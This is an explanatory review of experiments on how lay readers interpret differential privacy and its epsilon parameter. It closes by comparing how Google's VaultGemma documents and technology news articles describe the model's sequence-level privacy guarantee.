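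| Published charts | 41% | 5 | 1.64–2.40 | Yes |
| Police with a court order | 40% | 1 | 1.86 | No |

An odds ratio of 2.58 means that the odds of feeling safe were 2.58 times as high, not that 2.58 times as many people felt safe. If 20% of people who read nothing about DP thought hackers could not get their data, this ratio would mean that 39% of those who read the description thought so, which is still a large change for one sentence to produce. Cummings and colleagues made 36 such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so about two would have looked significant by chance. Eighteen were significant, which makes the overall effect convincing even though some individual results are weak.

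Whether the raised expectations were correct depends on where the system adds noise. All six protections hold under local DP, while a typical central system protects only the published charts. A respondent who came to believe that DP stops hackers would be right only under local DP. Training with DP-SGD is normally central. VaultGemma's ε, for example, limits what people can learn from the model but doesn't stop someone from breaking into Google's servers and copying the training text.

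On average, respondents were right about roughly half of the disclosures under central DP and fewer than half under local DP. They expected too much protection from central DP in some respects and too little from local DP in most.

None of the descriptions made people significantly more willing to share their data (odds ratios ranged from 0.94 to 1.48). This is surprising because, in the first survey, among people who cared about hacking, those told there was no risk of it had almost three times the odds of sharing compared with those told the risk was high. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the descriptions seldom addressed the particular disclosure that worried the reader.

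They did not test this explanation, but arithmetic makes it plausible. If a description convinces an extra 19% of readers that hackers can't get their data, and about half of readers care about hacking, then about one reader in ten both cares and changes their mind. An effect that small would be hard to detect in groups of about 170 people.

### Describing the method or the consequences

An earlier series of experiments did find that DP made people more willing to share. In *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020), Mechanical Turk workers imagined a health app with 14 questions, half of them on sensitive matters such as drug use and income. For each question, they chose whether the app could use their answer only on the phone, also on the company's server, or not at all.

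The first experiment's analysis included 465 people. Those who read a definition of central or local DP along with the benefits of sharing were more willing to send their sensitive answers to the server than those who read only about the benefits. The definition also increased trust, from 51% of people who read only about the benefits to about 65% of those who also read about central DP.

The difference from the 2021 survey by Cummings and colleagues probably comes from how carefully people read. Xiong and colleagues showed the description again to anyone who failed a question about it, and excluded 93 people from the first experiment who still failed at the end. Their results describe readers who could at least recognize the technique. The 2021 survey is closer to what happens when somebody reads one sentence about differential privacy in a news article.

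Even these more attentive readers did not share more when the protection was stronger. They let the server use 54% of their answers under central DP and 50% under local DP, although local DP protects them better in this setting. The text on central DP mentioned Harvard, the US Census Bureau, LinkedIn and Uber, while the text on local DP mentioned Google and Apple. When Xiong and colleagues removed the names in the next experiment, the gap disappeared. Readers who can't judge a technique may go by who uses it.

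The order reversed when the texts described consequences, with people letting the server use 59% of their answers under local DP and 53% under central DP. The new text on central DP warned that personal information "may be leaked if the company's database is compromised", while the one on local DP explained that the data would stay protected even if that happened.

A final experiment with 540 people tested understanding directly. It compared three kinds of text: a definition of the technique, a statement of consequences, and a step-by-step account of where the data go. The table shows the percentage of participants who correctly answered whether each group could see their real answers.

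| Who might see the real answer | Central: definition | Central: consequences | Central: data flow | Local: definition | Local: consequences | Local: data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who get into the database | 19% | 87% | 51% | 26% | 77% | 78% |
| The company's employees | 28% | 41% | 48% | 27% | 40% | 76% |
| Other companies that receive data | 52% | 52% | 59% | 32% | 51% | 76% |

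The statement of consequences worked very well for the one question it addressed. Readers learned that attackers could see the raw data in a central system, but most did not infer that the company's own employees could see it too, even though the two facts are technically almost the same. Readers who are told about one consequence therefore can't be relied on to infer the others.

These percentages do not measure over-trust by themselves, because "unsure" also counted as a wrong answer. The reasons people gave in another of the experiments show that mentioning the privacy technique reassured some people who did not understand it and made others suspicious. Of the 133 people who agreed to share sensitive data, 82 said they did so at least partly because of the technique, but only 28 of those 82 showed some understanding of it. Among all participants, 13% rated the description they had read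 as hard to understand. Of the 142 people who refused to share, 47 said they distrusted the technique.

### Can readers tell local from central protection?

In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) tried to write explanations that made this difference clear. They first tested metaphors, diagrams and tables modeled on nutrition labels in 24 interviews about an imaginary medical charity.

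The diagrams, which each showed a "privacy barrier" between the raw data and the published results, did worst. Two of the four people who saw the version for central DP said that the barrier would keep hackers out, although the diagram showed the hackers on the same side as the raw data. One of them later noticed the mistake and concluded that the system had "a backdoor". Other participants thought of DP as a firewall or as encryption. The comparison with encryption can mislead because people think of encrypted data as locked, while DP lets a limited amount of information through.

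An online survey of 698 people then compared the improved explanations. The tables, which listed who could see a person's data, were a promising way to set accurate expectations, but descriptions of how DP works were not enough on their own. Readers trusted the charity more when a table came with a short description of the method.

According to the table for local DP, hackers, employees and others "will not be able to see your information". This is a fair simplification for the small ε that Smart and colleagues assumed. At ε = 8, however, somebody who sees the altered data could become almost certain of the true answer. For a product with a large ε, the same table would correct readers' misunderstanding about who holds the raw data but mislead them about how well the noise hides it. Smart and colleagues suggest combining the tables with explanations of the privacy budget in future work.

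Other research is more favorable to pictures. In 2022, Aiping Xiong, who led the health-app experiments, and several colleagues published two experiments that used illustrations, with 595 participants in total. According to a review by Dibia and colleagues, showing the path of the data from collection to publication helped people understand how DP protects them at each stage, but the review gives no effect sizes. Still, *Models Matter* dropped its diagrams after interviews with only eight people, so its poor results may be due more to those particular drawings than to pictures in general.

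Dibia and colleagues conclude from the studies they reviewed that both ordinary users and people with technical backgrounds struggle to interpret differential privacy's parameters. All the participants in those studies lived in the United States or Europe, and many came from paid online panels. They are probably more used to reading instructions carefully than the average reader of a press release.

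### Hiding the strength or stating it without explanation

If people can't judge how strong a DP guarantee is, a company might gain from not disclosing its strength. Researchers use the term "privacy theatre" for presenting weak or meaningless protection as if it were meaningful. *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy* (Smart, Sood and Vaccaro, 2022) tested whether privacy theatre persuades people to share more.

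Researchers asked 308 American adults to upload a record of which of 200 websites they had visited in the past year. Participants were told that a program would flip some of their yes-or-no answers at random before the upload. They believed the request was real, but the researchers collected no browsing data and told them so afterwards.

| Chance that an answer is flipped | Published ε | Chance that any one answer is true |
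|---|---|---|
| 49% | 9 | 51% |
| 25% | 220 | 75% |
| 1% | 920 | 99% |

The middle row has the same flipping rate as the two-coin survey described earlier, where ε was 1.1, but its ε is 220 because it covers 200 answers instead of one. In the top row, each answer is nearly a coin toss, but the total ε of 9 is close to the upper end of what practitioners call reasonable. A reader who knew the usual guidelines but not the number of answers could not tell from ε alone how well the program hid a visit to any particular website.

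Each participant read one of three explanations:

- An excerpt from an Uber blog post praised DP and gave no information about its strength.
- A text adapted from Apple gave the value of ε without explaining it.
- The researchers' own text stated how many of the 200 answers would probably change, such as "about 98".

Smart and colleagues expected people to share more under weak protection if the explanation hid the weakness. They found no significant effect of either the explanation or ε on willingness to share. About three quarters of participants gave the same answer before and after reading about the protection, and only 36% were unwilling to share before reading about it. Many said they trusted the researchers, wanted to help or had nothing to hide.

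Nine people who had initially refused looked like an exception, because none of them changed their minds after reading the clear explanation of the weakest protection. *Understanding and Improving Privacy Communication* (Smart, 2024) reports a replication with 1,505 people, which was large enough to check such patterns. It again found no effect of the explanation or of ε, even among those who had initially refused.

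The closest anyone has come to testing a bare ε is the comparison between the groups that read Apple's text. Their explanations differed only in the number, which rose from 9 to 920, and willingness to share did not change detectably. This suggests that people largely ignored the number, but the evidence is weak.

The original experiment had only about 34 people in each group. By a rough calculation, groups of that size can reliably reveal only differences of at least about 33 percentage points. The replication had 167 people per group, which lowers that threshold to about 15 points, so it could still have missed a smaller effect.

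Reassuring text also accompanied the number. Apple's description included the promise that "we can never reproduce the true data", even at ε = 920, when 99% of the answers would have been true. Anyone who believed that promise had no reason to worry about an unfamiliar symbol. The decision to share data also isn't the same as trust in the technology, since people may doubt it but share with researchers they like, or believe in it and still refuse.

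An unexplained number may even make people less confident in their understanding. Readers of Apple's text rated their understanding lower than readers of the other two texts did. Smart and colleagues think the unexplained ε may be the reason, but the texts differed in many other ways. Participants generally overestimated their understanding.

Participants also made the mistake of trusting DP too little. In both this experiment and an earlier one with 365 people, 59% knew that a thief could not be certain which websites they had visited, but only 29% in the earlier experiment and 39% in this one knew that the same was true of the researchers. People are used to technology that keeps outsiders away from their data, and find it strange that DP can also protect them from the people who receive the data.

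### One number alone, or two side by side

Nobody seems to have tested whether readers rank products by ε. Dibia and colleagues write in their review that users often assume a lower ε always improves privacy. They cite the 2021 survey by Cummings and colleagues for this, but none of the descriptions in that survey contained an ε.

Some studies have tested whether people can compare strengths of protection when they can see what the strengths mean. In a study by Bullek and colleagues (2017), summarized by Xiong and colleagues, people answered sensitive questions using a virtual spinner that sometimes replaced the true answer. After trying three settings, participants chose one for a last, very sensitive question. Three quarters chose the most protective setting, 5% the middle one and 20% the least protective. Some of the last group disliked the noise because they wanted to answer truthfully.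 Most people therefore preferred stronger protection when they could watch it work, and later experiments that expressed ε as odds point to the same conclusion. Readers who see only "ε = 2" and "ε = 8" have no comparable information about what the protection does.

Psychological research on how people judge unfamiliar numbers in other fields suggests what may happen with ε. In an experiment published in 1996, Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered more for the intact dictionary ($24 versus $20), while people who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 versus $19).

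Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, but everyone can judge a torn cover. People could use the number of entries only when they had another dictionary's number to compare it with.

If the same holds for ε, a reader who sees a single value will mostly ignore it and judge the product by other things, such as the words "differential privacy" or the developer's reputation. The null result for Apple's text and the effect of company names in the health-app experiments both fit this prediction. Readers would give ε much more weight in a table of several models, because they could see that 2 is smaller than 8.

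Seeing both dictionaries helped people notice a relevant difference, because a dictionary with more entries is more complete. But a smaller ε indicates better protection only if the two guarantees are otherwise comparable. In a table, a chatbot with DP fine-tuning at ε = 0.1 would look safer than VaultGemma, even though the chatbot's guarantee doesn't cover pretraining. Showing two values side by side could therefore make readers' judgments more confident and less accurate.

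Some readers might also mistake a larger ε for stronger privacy. Dibia and colleagues contrast ε with encryption, where a longer key means stronger security. A person who applies that rule to ε would prefer a model with ε = 8 to one with ε = 2. The term "privacy budget" may add to the confusion, since a bigger budget usually sounds better.

Anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen, could also affect how readers interpret ε. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Similarly, people might judge later values of ε against the first widely reported one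 for a language model, whether or not it was a sensible choice. The analogy is loose, because readers of a model announcement don't usually estimate anything on the scale of ε.

Expert opinion can't replace the missing evidence, because the specialists interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) disagreed about whether ε matters to the general public at all. Researchers could run an experiment without much difficulty. They could show each person in one group one of four announcements of a language model: one that mentions no privacy technique, one with only the label "differential privacy", and two that add ε = 0.1 or ε = 8 to the label. They could then ask how likely the model is to reveal a private text from its training data. Another group could choose between two models, one of which has the smaller ε but protects much less of its data. If Hsee's explanation applies, people who see one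 announcement will give similar answers for 0.1 and 8, while those who compare two models will choose the one with the smaller ε even though it protects less data.

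## Explanations of epsilon that have been tested on non-experts

Explanations that replace ε with the chance of a specific event have been more successful. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) reports the most thorough test so far, with 963 adults in the United States. The survey never used the term "differential privacy", so participants could not look it up.

### A survey about a manager

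Participants imagined that their company was asking everyone on their team whether they felt adequately supported by their manager. They wanted to answer "no", but a manager who suspected this might retaliate, for example by giving them extra work or trying to get them fired. The company would collect the true answers and send the manager only the number of "no" answers, with random noise added. In one version, participants could decline to take part, and in the other they had to answer but could lie. More than three quarters said they were concerned or very concerned about retaliation.

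Each participant then read one of five texts.

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Odds in words | How many of 100 possible reports would lead the manager to believe the person had answered "no", if they took part and if they did not |
| Odds with icons | The same two numbers, with arrays of small icons to illustrate them |
| Sample reports | Five totals the manager might receive if the person took part, and five if they did not |
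| Standard description | A general account of DP adapted from Xiong and colleagues, with nothing about its strength |
| No protection | The scenario alone, with no privacy method |

The first three texts came in versions for ε = 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 4.

Two true-or-false questions tested whether participants understood that the manager would be more likely to suspect a "no" if they really gave one, and whether they could tell if the manager would be more than twice as likely to suspect it. The second statement is true at ε = 2 and 4 but false at 0.1 and 0.5. Participants also rated how well they understood the protection, whether they had enough information and how confident they felt about deciding. They then said whether they would take part or, in the compulsory version, answer truthfully.

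### Where the two numbers come from

At ε = 0.5, participants read that if they did not take part, 39 out of 100 potential reports would lead the manager to believe they had answered "no", and that if they did take part, 61 out of 100 would.

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the manager already knows that everyone else will answer "yes". The true number of "no" answers is then 1 if the employee takes part and 0 if not. The company adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε, and the manager sees only the result. A manager who starts out 50% sure that the employee took part will pick whichever true number makes the result more likely. Since the noise is symmetric, the manager will pick 1 if the result is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below.

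If the employee stays out, the manager wrongly suspects a "no" whenever the noise is greater than 0.5. Out of 100 reports, this happens in

x = 100 × P(noise > 0.5) = 50 × e^(−ε/2)

At ε = 0.5, x is 50 × e^(−0.25), or about 39. If the employee takes part, the manager is right whenever the noise is greater than −0.5, so y = 100 − x = 61.

| ε | Reports that point to "no" if the employee stays out (x) | If the employee takes part (y) | Highest belief the manager can reach |
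|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 39 of 100 | 61 of 100 | 62% |
| 2 | 18 of 100 | 82 of 100 | 88% |
| 4 | 7 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 98% |

The last column comes from the belief formula for a manager who starts at 50%, whereas y counts every report that tips the manager even slightly past 50%. At ε = 0.1, 52 of 100 reports "lead" the manager to believe the employee answered "no", but the manager can never be more than 52.5% sure. Readers may imagine a much firmer belief, so the wording can exaggerate the risk when ε is small. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* uses the same scenario but gives the manager's belief instead of a share of reports.

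The two numbers also depend on the type of noise. Nanayakkara and colleagues note that the same method works for Gaussian noise. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 0.5, which gives 40 and 60 instead of 18 and 82. A company therefore can't copy the numbers from the table just because its ε is the same.

The numbers also depend on the manager's initial suspicion. If the manager starts at 20% instead of 50%, only a result above about 0.85 will convince them, and the numbers for ε = 2 become 9 and 63. A manager who starts at 10% can reach at most 45%, so no report will convince them and both numbers are 0. These zeros would look like perfect protection, even though the manager's suspicion could more than quadruple.

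Both numbers need the same denominator because people tend to pay more attention to the first number in a ratio than to the ratio itself. Many judge 1 in 10 less likely than 10 in 100. In an experiment Kimihiko Yamagishi published in 1997, people rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people as more dangerous than one that kills 24.14 out of 100. If a company wrote "2 in 5" for staying out and "61 in 100" for taking part, the added risk would look far larger than it is. The denominator should also stay the same across values of ε, so readers can compare different strengths of protection.

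### Better answers without a stronger feeling of understanding

The table gives the main results as odds ratios. A dash means that there was no statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Compared with | Odds in words | Odds with icons | Sample reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Sample reports | 4.68 | 7.56 | (reference) |
| Correct answers | No protection | – | 2.36 | 0.32 |
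| Feeling of understanding | Standard description | – | – | – |
| Feeling of having enough information | Standard description | 1.76 | 1.66 | – |
| Confidence in deciding | Standard description | – | – | – |
| Willingness to share | Standard description | 2.45 | 1.93 | Nearly 4 |
| Willingness to share | No protection | 1.97 | – | About 3 |

The effects on comprehension are large. If 20% of people shown sample reports had answered both questions correctly, the odds ratios would imply correct answers from about 54% of people shown odds in words and 65% of people shown odds with icons.

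Sample reports may have done badly partly because five examples are too few. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, while the employee's answer changes the total by 1. Almost half the time, five reports drawn for taking part will have a lower average than five drawn for staying out, so readers who took the examples at face value could easily draw the wrong conclusion. One participant asked for the chances that the manager would get a higher number, which is what the odds explanations provided.

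The two comprehension questions suited the odds format, since anyone who compares 39 with 61 can answer them. Correct answers therefore show that people could read off how much their own choice changed the risk, not that they understood differential privacy in general. The change in risk is what they needed to know to decide.

None of the three explanations made people feel they understood the protection better than the standard description did. Confidence was also a poor guide to comprehension. Men and people with better internet skills were more confident that they understood, but their comprehension scores were not detectably higher. Scores were higher among people with better numeracy, the ability to work with numbers and probabilities (odds ratio 2.23), though these people were not detectably more confident.

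### Percentages, numeracy and false confidence

An earlier experiment shows that adding a number is not enough. Franzen, Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues (2022), in *Am I Private and If So, how Many?*, borrowed formats that doctors use to explain medical risks. They asked 343 Mechanical Turk workers to imagine that a ride-sharing app would pass their travel data to a local authority, protected at ε = 0.1. Under the belief formula, this ε raises the risk from 50% to at most 52%.

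Six groups saw this risk written as either "52%" or "26 out of 50". Some saw the number alone, some also saw the 50% chance of a correct guess without the data, and some saw the chance that the data would not expose them. A seventh group read a description without numbers.

Participants answered four true-or-false questions, such as whether people who share nothing face any risk. They got 1.74 right on average, while random guessing would give 2. With 343 participants, chance is very unlikely to explain the shortfall, so many must have had wrong ideas about the protection or misread the questions. Scores did not differ significantly between the seven groups. Those who read the description without numbers felt most confident, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.6 to 5.1 for the others, though only one of these differences was significant.

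The wording may explain part of the failure. Participants read that at most 26 out of 50 statistics "will reveal whether you visited a location". This makes very strong protection sound as if it fails half the time, when the risk rises only from 25 to 26 out of 50. The group shown both numbers had the highest comprehension score (1.98) and the lowest confidence (4.58), but its lead in comprehension could be due to chance.

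Franzen and colleagues compare the risk with a world in which nobody collects the data. An employee can't usually stop a company survey, so Nanayakkara and colleagues instead compare the risk of taking part with the risk of staying out while everyone else's answers stay the same, and they include this comparison in every explanation.

Franzen and colleagues also warn that several of the texts made people with low numeracy overconfident, but their evidence for this is thin. The pattern was significant for only one of the 18 combinations of text and numeracy level they analyzed, and about one would look significant by chance. The finding that numerate readers understand more is better supported. Both experiments give companies reason to test explanations on people with low numeracy. About half of Franzen and colleagues' participants fell into the lowest of four numeracy levels.

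False confidence also appeared in a comparison of DP with k-anonymity, which hides each person in a group of at least k. Nuñez von Voigt, Mehner and Tschorsch (2024), in *From Theory to Comprehension*, asked 90 students in Berlin to imagine a school survey on drug use whose results parents could query. Each student read one of three explanations of DP and an explanation of k-anonymity with k = 4, which leaves a one in four chance of linking an entry to the right person.

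The first explanation was the formal definition. The second gave the highest risk that someone learns a student's true answer. The third used randomized response and gave the chance that the database contains the true answer. For a yes-or-no question, this chance equals the risk in the second explanation.

| Explanation of DP | Students | Felt understanding of DP (0 to 1) | Felt understanding of k-anonymity | Correct answers on DP | Correct answers on k-anonymity |
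|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal definition | 33 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 43% | 76% |
| Risk as a percentage | 27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 51% | 77% |
| Randomized response | 30 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 50% | 73% |

In a study by Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues, students who read an explanation of DP based on randomized response felt almost as sure about DP as about k-anonymity, but they answered only half of the DP questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. The researchers conclude that students understood DP best through this explanation, but that is true mainly of how well students thought they understood it. Most of the 90 students were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so the general public might do worse. The k-anonymity questions may also have been easier, as the researchers acknowledge.

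k-anonymity was much easier to understand even though it gives a weaker guarantee, which makes Cyffers's worry that decision-makers will prefer it more plausible.

### Metaphors and interactive displays

Pictures can convey the basic idea without any numbers, but people also infer things from them that they don't show. For *Exploring User-Suitable Metaphors for Differentially Private Data Analyses*, Karegar, Alaqra and Fischer-Hübner (2022) interviewed 30 people without a computing background about an imaginary health app that estimates stress from selfies. Ten heard about local DP, ten about central DP and ten about DP for a machine-learning model that several companies train together.

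| Metaphor | Used for | Misreadings or difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Spinner that decides whether to give a true or a random answer | Local DP | Hard to apply to data other than yes-or-no answers |
| Pixelated selfie | Local DP | Somebody could remove the pixels; the method is a kind of encryption |
| Pixelated blend of many selfies | Central DP | Blending the pictures is protection enough |
| Brain with some connections grayed out | Jointly trained model | The picture shows the user's own brain |

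Most people understood from the metaphors that more distortion means more privacy and less accuracy. The spinner conveyed deniability best. Almost everyone who saw it realized that nobody could tell the true answers from the random ones, and it did not make people think the process was reversible.

Some participants misunderstood the method when it was explained with pixelated pictures. One distrusted it because "it's very easy to reverse it", but an observer can't subtract noise whose value they don't know. Others trusted it for the wrong reason, because they thought that blending many selfies already hid each face. The example of a distinctive spot on one person's lips, which may still be visible in the blend but disappear once noise is added, helped to correct this.

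The choice of metaphor also affected how private the system seemed. The people who heard about local DP saw both the spinner and the pixelated selfie, and almost half preferred the system with the spinner, partly because they thought it gave better protection. Both metaphors described the same kind of system, so a metaphor can change people's trust even when the protection stays the same. The pictures also show only "more" or "less" noise, so readers can't learn from them what a particular ε means.

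Interactive displays can show how the risk changes with ε. Ashena, Inel and colleagues (2024) tested several such displays for explaining DP and adjusting ε in *Casual Users and Rational Choices within Differential Privacy*. The study had 426 participants, according to a notice from their research group (Kyriakou, 2024, *New Paper in IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P)*). Adjusting ε is harder than judging a fixed guarantee because people have to weigh their own privacy against the accuracy of the results.

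Their choices may also depend on the type of app and who would receive the data. The preferred balance varied with both in *Understanding People's Personalized and Contextual Choices of Differential Privacy* (2025), a pilot survey of 23 people, but the sample is too small to show how much.

### Whether willingness follows the strength of protection

In the workplace experiment, the odds explanations improved comprehension compared with sample reports and roughly doubled the odds of sharing data compared with the standard description. An explanation that persuades more people to share their data therefore hasn't necessarily misled them. Some may have overestimated the risk until they saw the numbers. One participant reasoned, correctly for ε = 0.1, that taking part made the manager only slightly more likely to suspect them, so they might as well give their opinion.

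Sample reports had the worst comprehension and the most sharing. Increased sharing can come from understanding or confusion, and the increase alone does not show which.

A more informative test is whether people become less willing to share as the protection gets weaker, and in this experiment they did. Each increase of 1 in ε multiplied the odds of sharing by 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.89), so the odds at ε = 4 were less than half the odds at ε = 0.1. If 70% of people had agreed to share at ε = 0.1, about 51% would have agreed at ε = 4.

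By contrast, Smart and colleagues found no detectable effect of an unexplained ε in their browsing-history experiment. The settings differ, but together the results fit the idea that people can respond to the strength of a guarantee once they know what it means for them.

Nanayakkara and colleagues report one overall effect of ε across their three explanations, so it is unclear whether all three made people equally sensitive to ε. The table gives rough estimates of the odds of sharing, calculated by combining that effect with the average differences between the groups. The odds are relative to those of people who had no protection (set to 1).

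| Explanation | ε = 0.1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds in words | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Odds with icons | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Sample reports | 4.2 | 1.8 |

At ε = 4, the manager would guess correctly 93 times out of 100, which is little better than no protection. People who saw the odds seem to have understood this, since they were about as willing to share as people without protection. People who saw sample reports were noticeably more willing to share than people without protection, which is consistent with over-trust. These estimates are uncertain because they assume that ε had the same effect in every group, and because the differences between groups have wide margins of error.

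The standard description can't pass this kind of test, however clear it is, because its text is the same at every ε and gives readers no way to adjust their trust to the actual protection.

Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth (2024), in *Communicating the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, tested ways of explaining privacy risk on 378 people who were deciding whether to donate data. An interactive graphic best helped people make decisions that matched their own privacy concerns. The risk information did not change how many people donated, but that does not mean it had no effect, because the total can stay the same if worried people refuse more often and unworried people agree more often.

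Columbia University's *DSI Cybersecurity Center Seminar* (2025) announced results from an online experiment with 734 people. Privacy guarantees significantly affected how participants saw the data collection and whether they were willing to share. This supports the finding that people respond to guarantees, but it does not show whether their trust matches the strength of those guarantees.

In the workplace survey, some participants' decisions had little to do with the privacy protection. They said they would answer truthfully regardless, because they refused to lie or wanted to improve conditions for their coworkers. Nanayakkara and colleagues asked participants how concerned they were about retaliation, but not how likely they thought the manager was to work out their answer. Asking for that estimate before and after the explanation would let researchers compare it with the true odds and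 see who trusted the protection too much or too little.

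## Epsilon in technical reports, model cards, the press and legal disclosures

Google described VaultGemma's privacy guarantee in a technical report, a blog post, a product page and a model card (a short standard document that accompanies a released model). All four give the same ε and δ, but only some state which data the ε covers.

### One guarantee in four documents

The *VaultGemma* report has the fullest statement, in a section on how Google built its training batches. Google calls ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ a "sequence-level DP guarantee" and defines a sequence as 1,024 tokens "after sampling and packing". It also warns that repeated sequences count as separate privacy units. The adjacency rule is in the next section.

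A reader who stops at the introduction gets the impression of a broader guarantee, because Google writes there that DP lets the model learn without being "overly influenced by any single document or user's data". The guarantee at ε = 2 covers a whole document only if the document fits in one sequence and occurs once, and Google did not use the user as its privacy unit. The abstract on Google's *VaultGemma* publication page gives neither epsilon nor the privacy unit.

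The *VaultGemma* blog post explains the privacy unit best. Google writes that the privacy parameters and the unit "together determine what the trained model can learn", and describes how it cut the documents into sequences. The post leaves out the adjacency rule and the warning that repeated sequences count separately. The second omission does little harm, because the post also says that VaultGemma can generally provide facts found in many sequences, which non-experts can understand without knowing what a privacy unit is.

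Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page puts "sequence-level" next to both numbers but doesn't define it. A reader could take a sequence to be a sentence, a document or a whole conversation. The page has no warning about repeated facts. It also claims that VaultGemma "helps ensure privacy compliance" and that developers can use it to train custom models that are "private by design". Both claims go beyond the guarantee. Compliance also depends on matters ε does not measure, such as whether a company was allowed to use the data. A custom model has no guarantee for the customer's own data unless the customer also trains with DP.

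People who download the model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, see the model card. Google gives ε and δ twice in the card, under training data and in a list of risks, but refers to "individual examples" and does not say in either place that the unit is a sequence. In machine learning, an example is one record used in training, so a specialist who already knows how Google divided the text can read the phrase correctly. Other readers could easily take an example to be a web page or one person's details. The card mentions 1,024 tokens only as the maximum length of the model's input.

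The claim also gets stronger as the card goes on. The card first describes DP accurately, as a limit on how much the model's outputs can reveal about any single training example. Further down, Google writes that it uses DP to ensure that the model's parameters "do not memorize individual training examples", which turns a limit into a claim of no memorization. The difference hardly matters for a long secret that occurs in one sequence, but for a text that occurs in 40 sequences, the limit is too weak to support the second claim.

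The card also suggests VaultGemma for sensitive work where it is critical that the base model "does not carry risks from public pre-training data". According to the blog post, some of that risk remains, since the model can learn a home address that appears on many pages. The card's list of limitations, where a warning would fit, covers weaker performance, biased or incomplete data, factual errors and trouble with sarcasm, but not the privacy unit or repeated text.

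| | Technical report | Blog post | Product page | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε and δ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Unit | Sequence | Sequence | Sequence | "Training example" |
| Length of the unit | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens | Not given | Not given |
| Repeated text | Repeats count as separate units | Facts in many sequences can be learned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Adjacency rule | Zero-out | Not given | Not given | Not given |
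| Size of the memorization test | About 1 million samples | Not given | No test mentioned | Not given |

The last row matters because the blog post and the card both report "no detectable memorization", and Google adds in the card that this "strongly validates" its training method. Readers also need to know how models trained without DP do on the same test. *Masking Private Data in Training Sets*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without DP, reproduced 0.0005% of the examples, or about five in a million. VaultGemma reproduced none, which is better, but a model with no privacy guarantee also passed almost perfectly. The comparison with Gemma 2 2B is more favorable to DP. That model's training recipe is closer to VaultGemma's, and it reproduced 0.04%, or about 400 in a million.

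These documents differ in purpose and length, and their wording does not show why Google left a detail out of one and kept it in another. Someone who reads only the model card sees both numbers but cannot tell how much text the privacy guarantee covers.

### What technology journalists wrote

Journalists at several technology outlets covered VaultGemma without printing ε or δ, so their readers could not have put too much trust in the number. Those readers saw the term "differential privacy" and a journalist's account of what it achieves, similar to the descriptions Cummings and colleagues tested in their survey. The descriptions in the survey often raised expectations of protection, and several of the articles promised more than those descriptions did.

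The most common change was to present a limit on leakage as a guarantee that leakage is impossible. SiliconANGLE's *Google's VaultGemma sets new standards for privacy-preserving AI performance* (2025) described the model as working "without any risk of exposing its training data". It mentions the 1,024 tokens only as a way to save computing power, so readers don't learn that this is also the amount of text the guarantee protects. Techzine's *Google launches VaultGemma* reported that the model "cannot remember or leak sensitive data", and SiliconANGLE used the same words, so the two articles may share a source and should not count as independent readings of Google's documents.

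The Decoder's *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI* was more careful, reporting that "in theory", confidential documents in the training data "could not be reconstructed later". This is nearly true for a document that occurs once, even a long one, because each 1,024-token piece has its own guarantee at ε = 2. The model is at most about 7.4 times as likely to produce an unguessable passage from a piece as a model that never saw that piece (δ adds a negligible amount).

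The claim is not guaranteed to hold if the document leaked and dozens of websites copied it. It is also too strong for details that recur throughout a long document, such as a client's name in a contract, because they appear in many sequences. The Decoder kept the qualifier "in theory" but left out the unit and the exception for repeated text.

The same article called it "statistically impossible" to trace the model's outputs back to specific examples. The formal guarantee is weaker, since ε = 2 still allows an attacker's confidence to rise from 50% to 88%.

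Other articles changed the unit from a piece of text to a person. Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling* described DP as limiting what a model can reveal about "any one person". That fairly describes user-level DP, which Google did not use for VaultGemma. Digital Watch's *Privacy-preserving AI gets a boost with Google's VaultGemma model* similarly described DP as preventing "the identification of individuals". A person mentioned on 40 web pages would get far less protection than either description implies.

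Digital Watch, Help Net Security, SiliconANGLE and Techzine also wrote that DP adds noise to the data, but DP-SGD trains on the original text and adds noise to the model's updates. A reader who believes that Google scrambled the training data may conclude that a hacker who broke into its servers would find only scrambled text. Surveys have found the same misunderstanding among people who read short descriptions of DP.

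Help Net Security reported that external reviewers had independently verified the guarantee and that Google had trained the model partly on synthetic data. Neither claim has any basis in Google's four documents, which mention no outside review and describe the training data as web documents, code and scientific or mathematical text. The error about outside review may matter more than a missing δ, because readers who believe that outsiders checked the privacy accounting have good reason to trust the model more.

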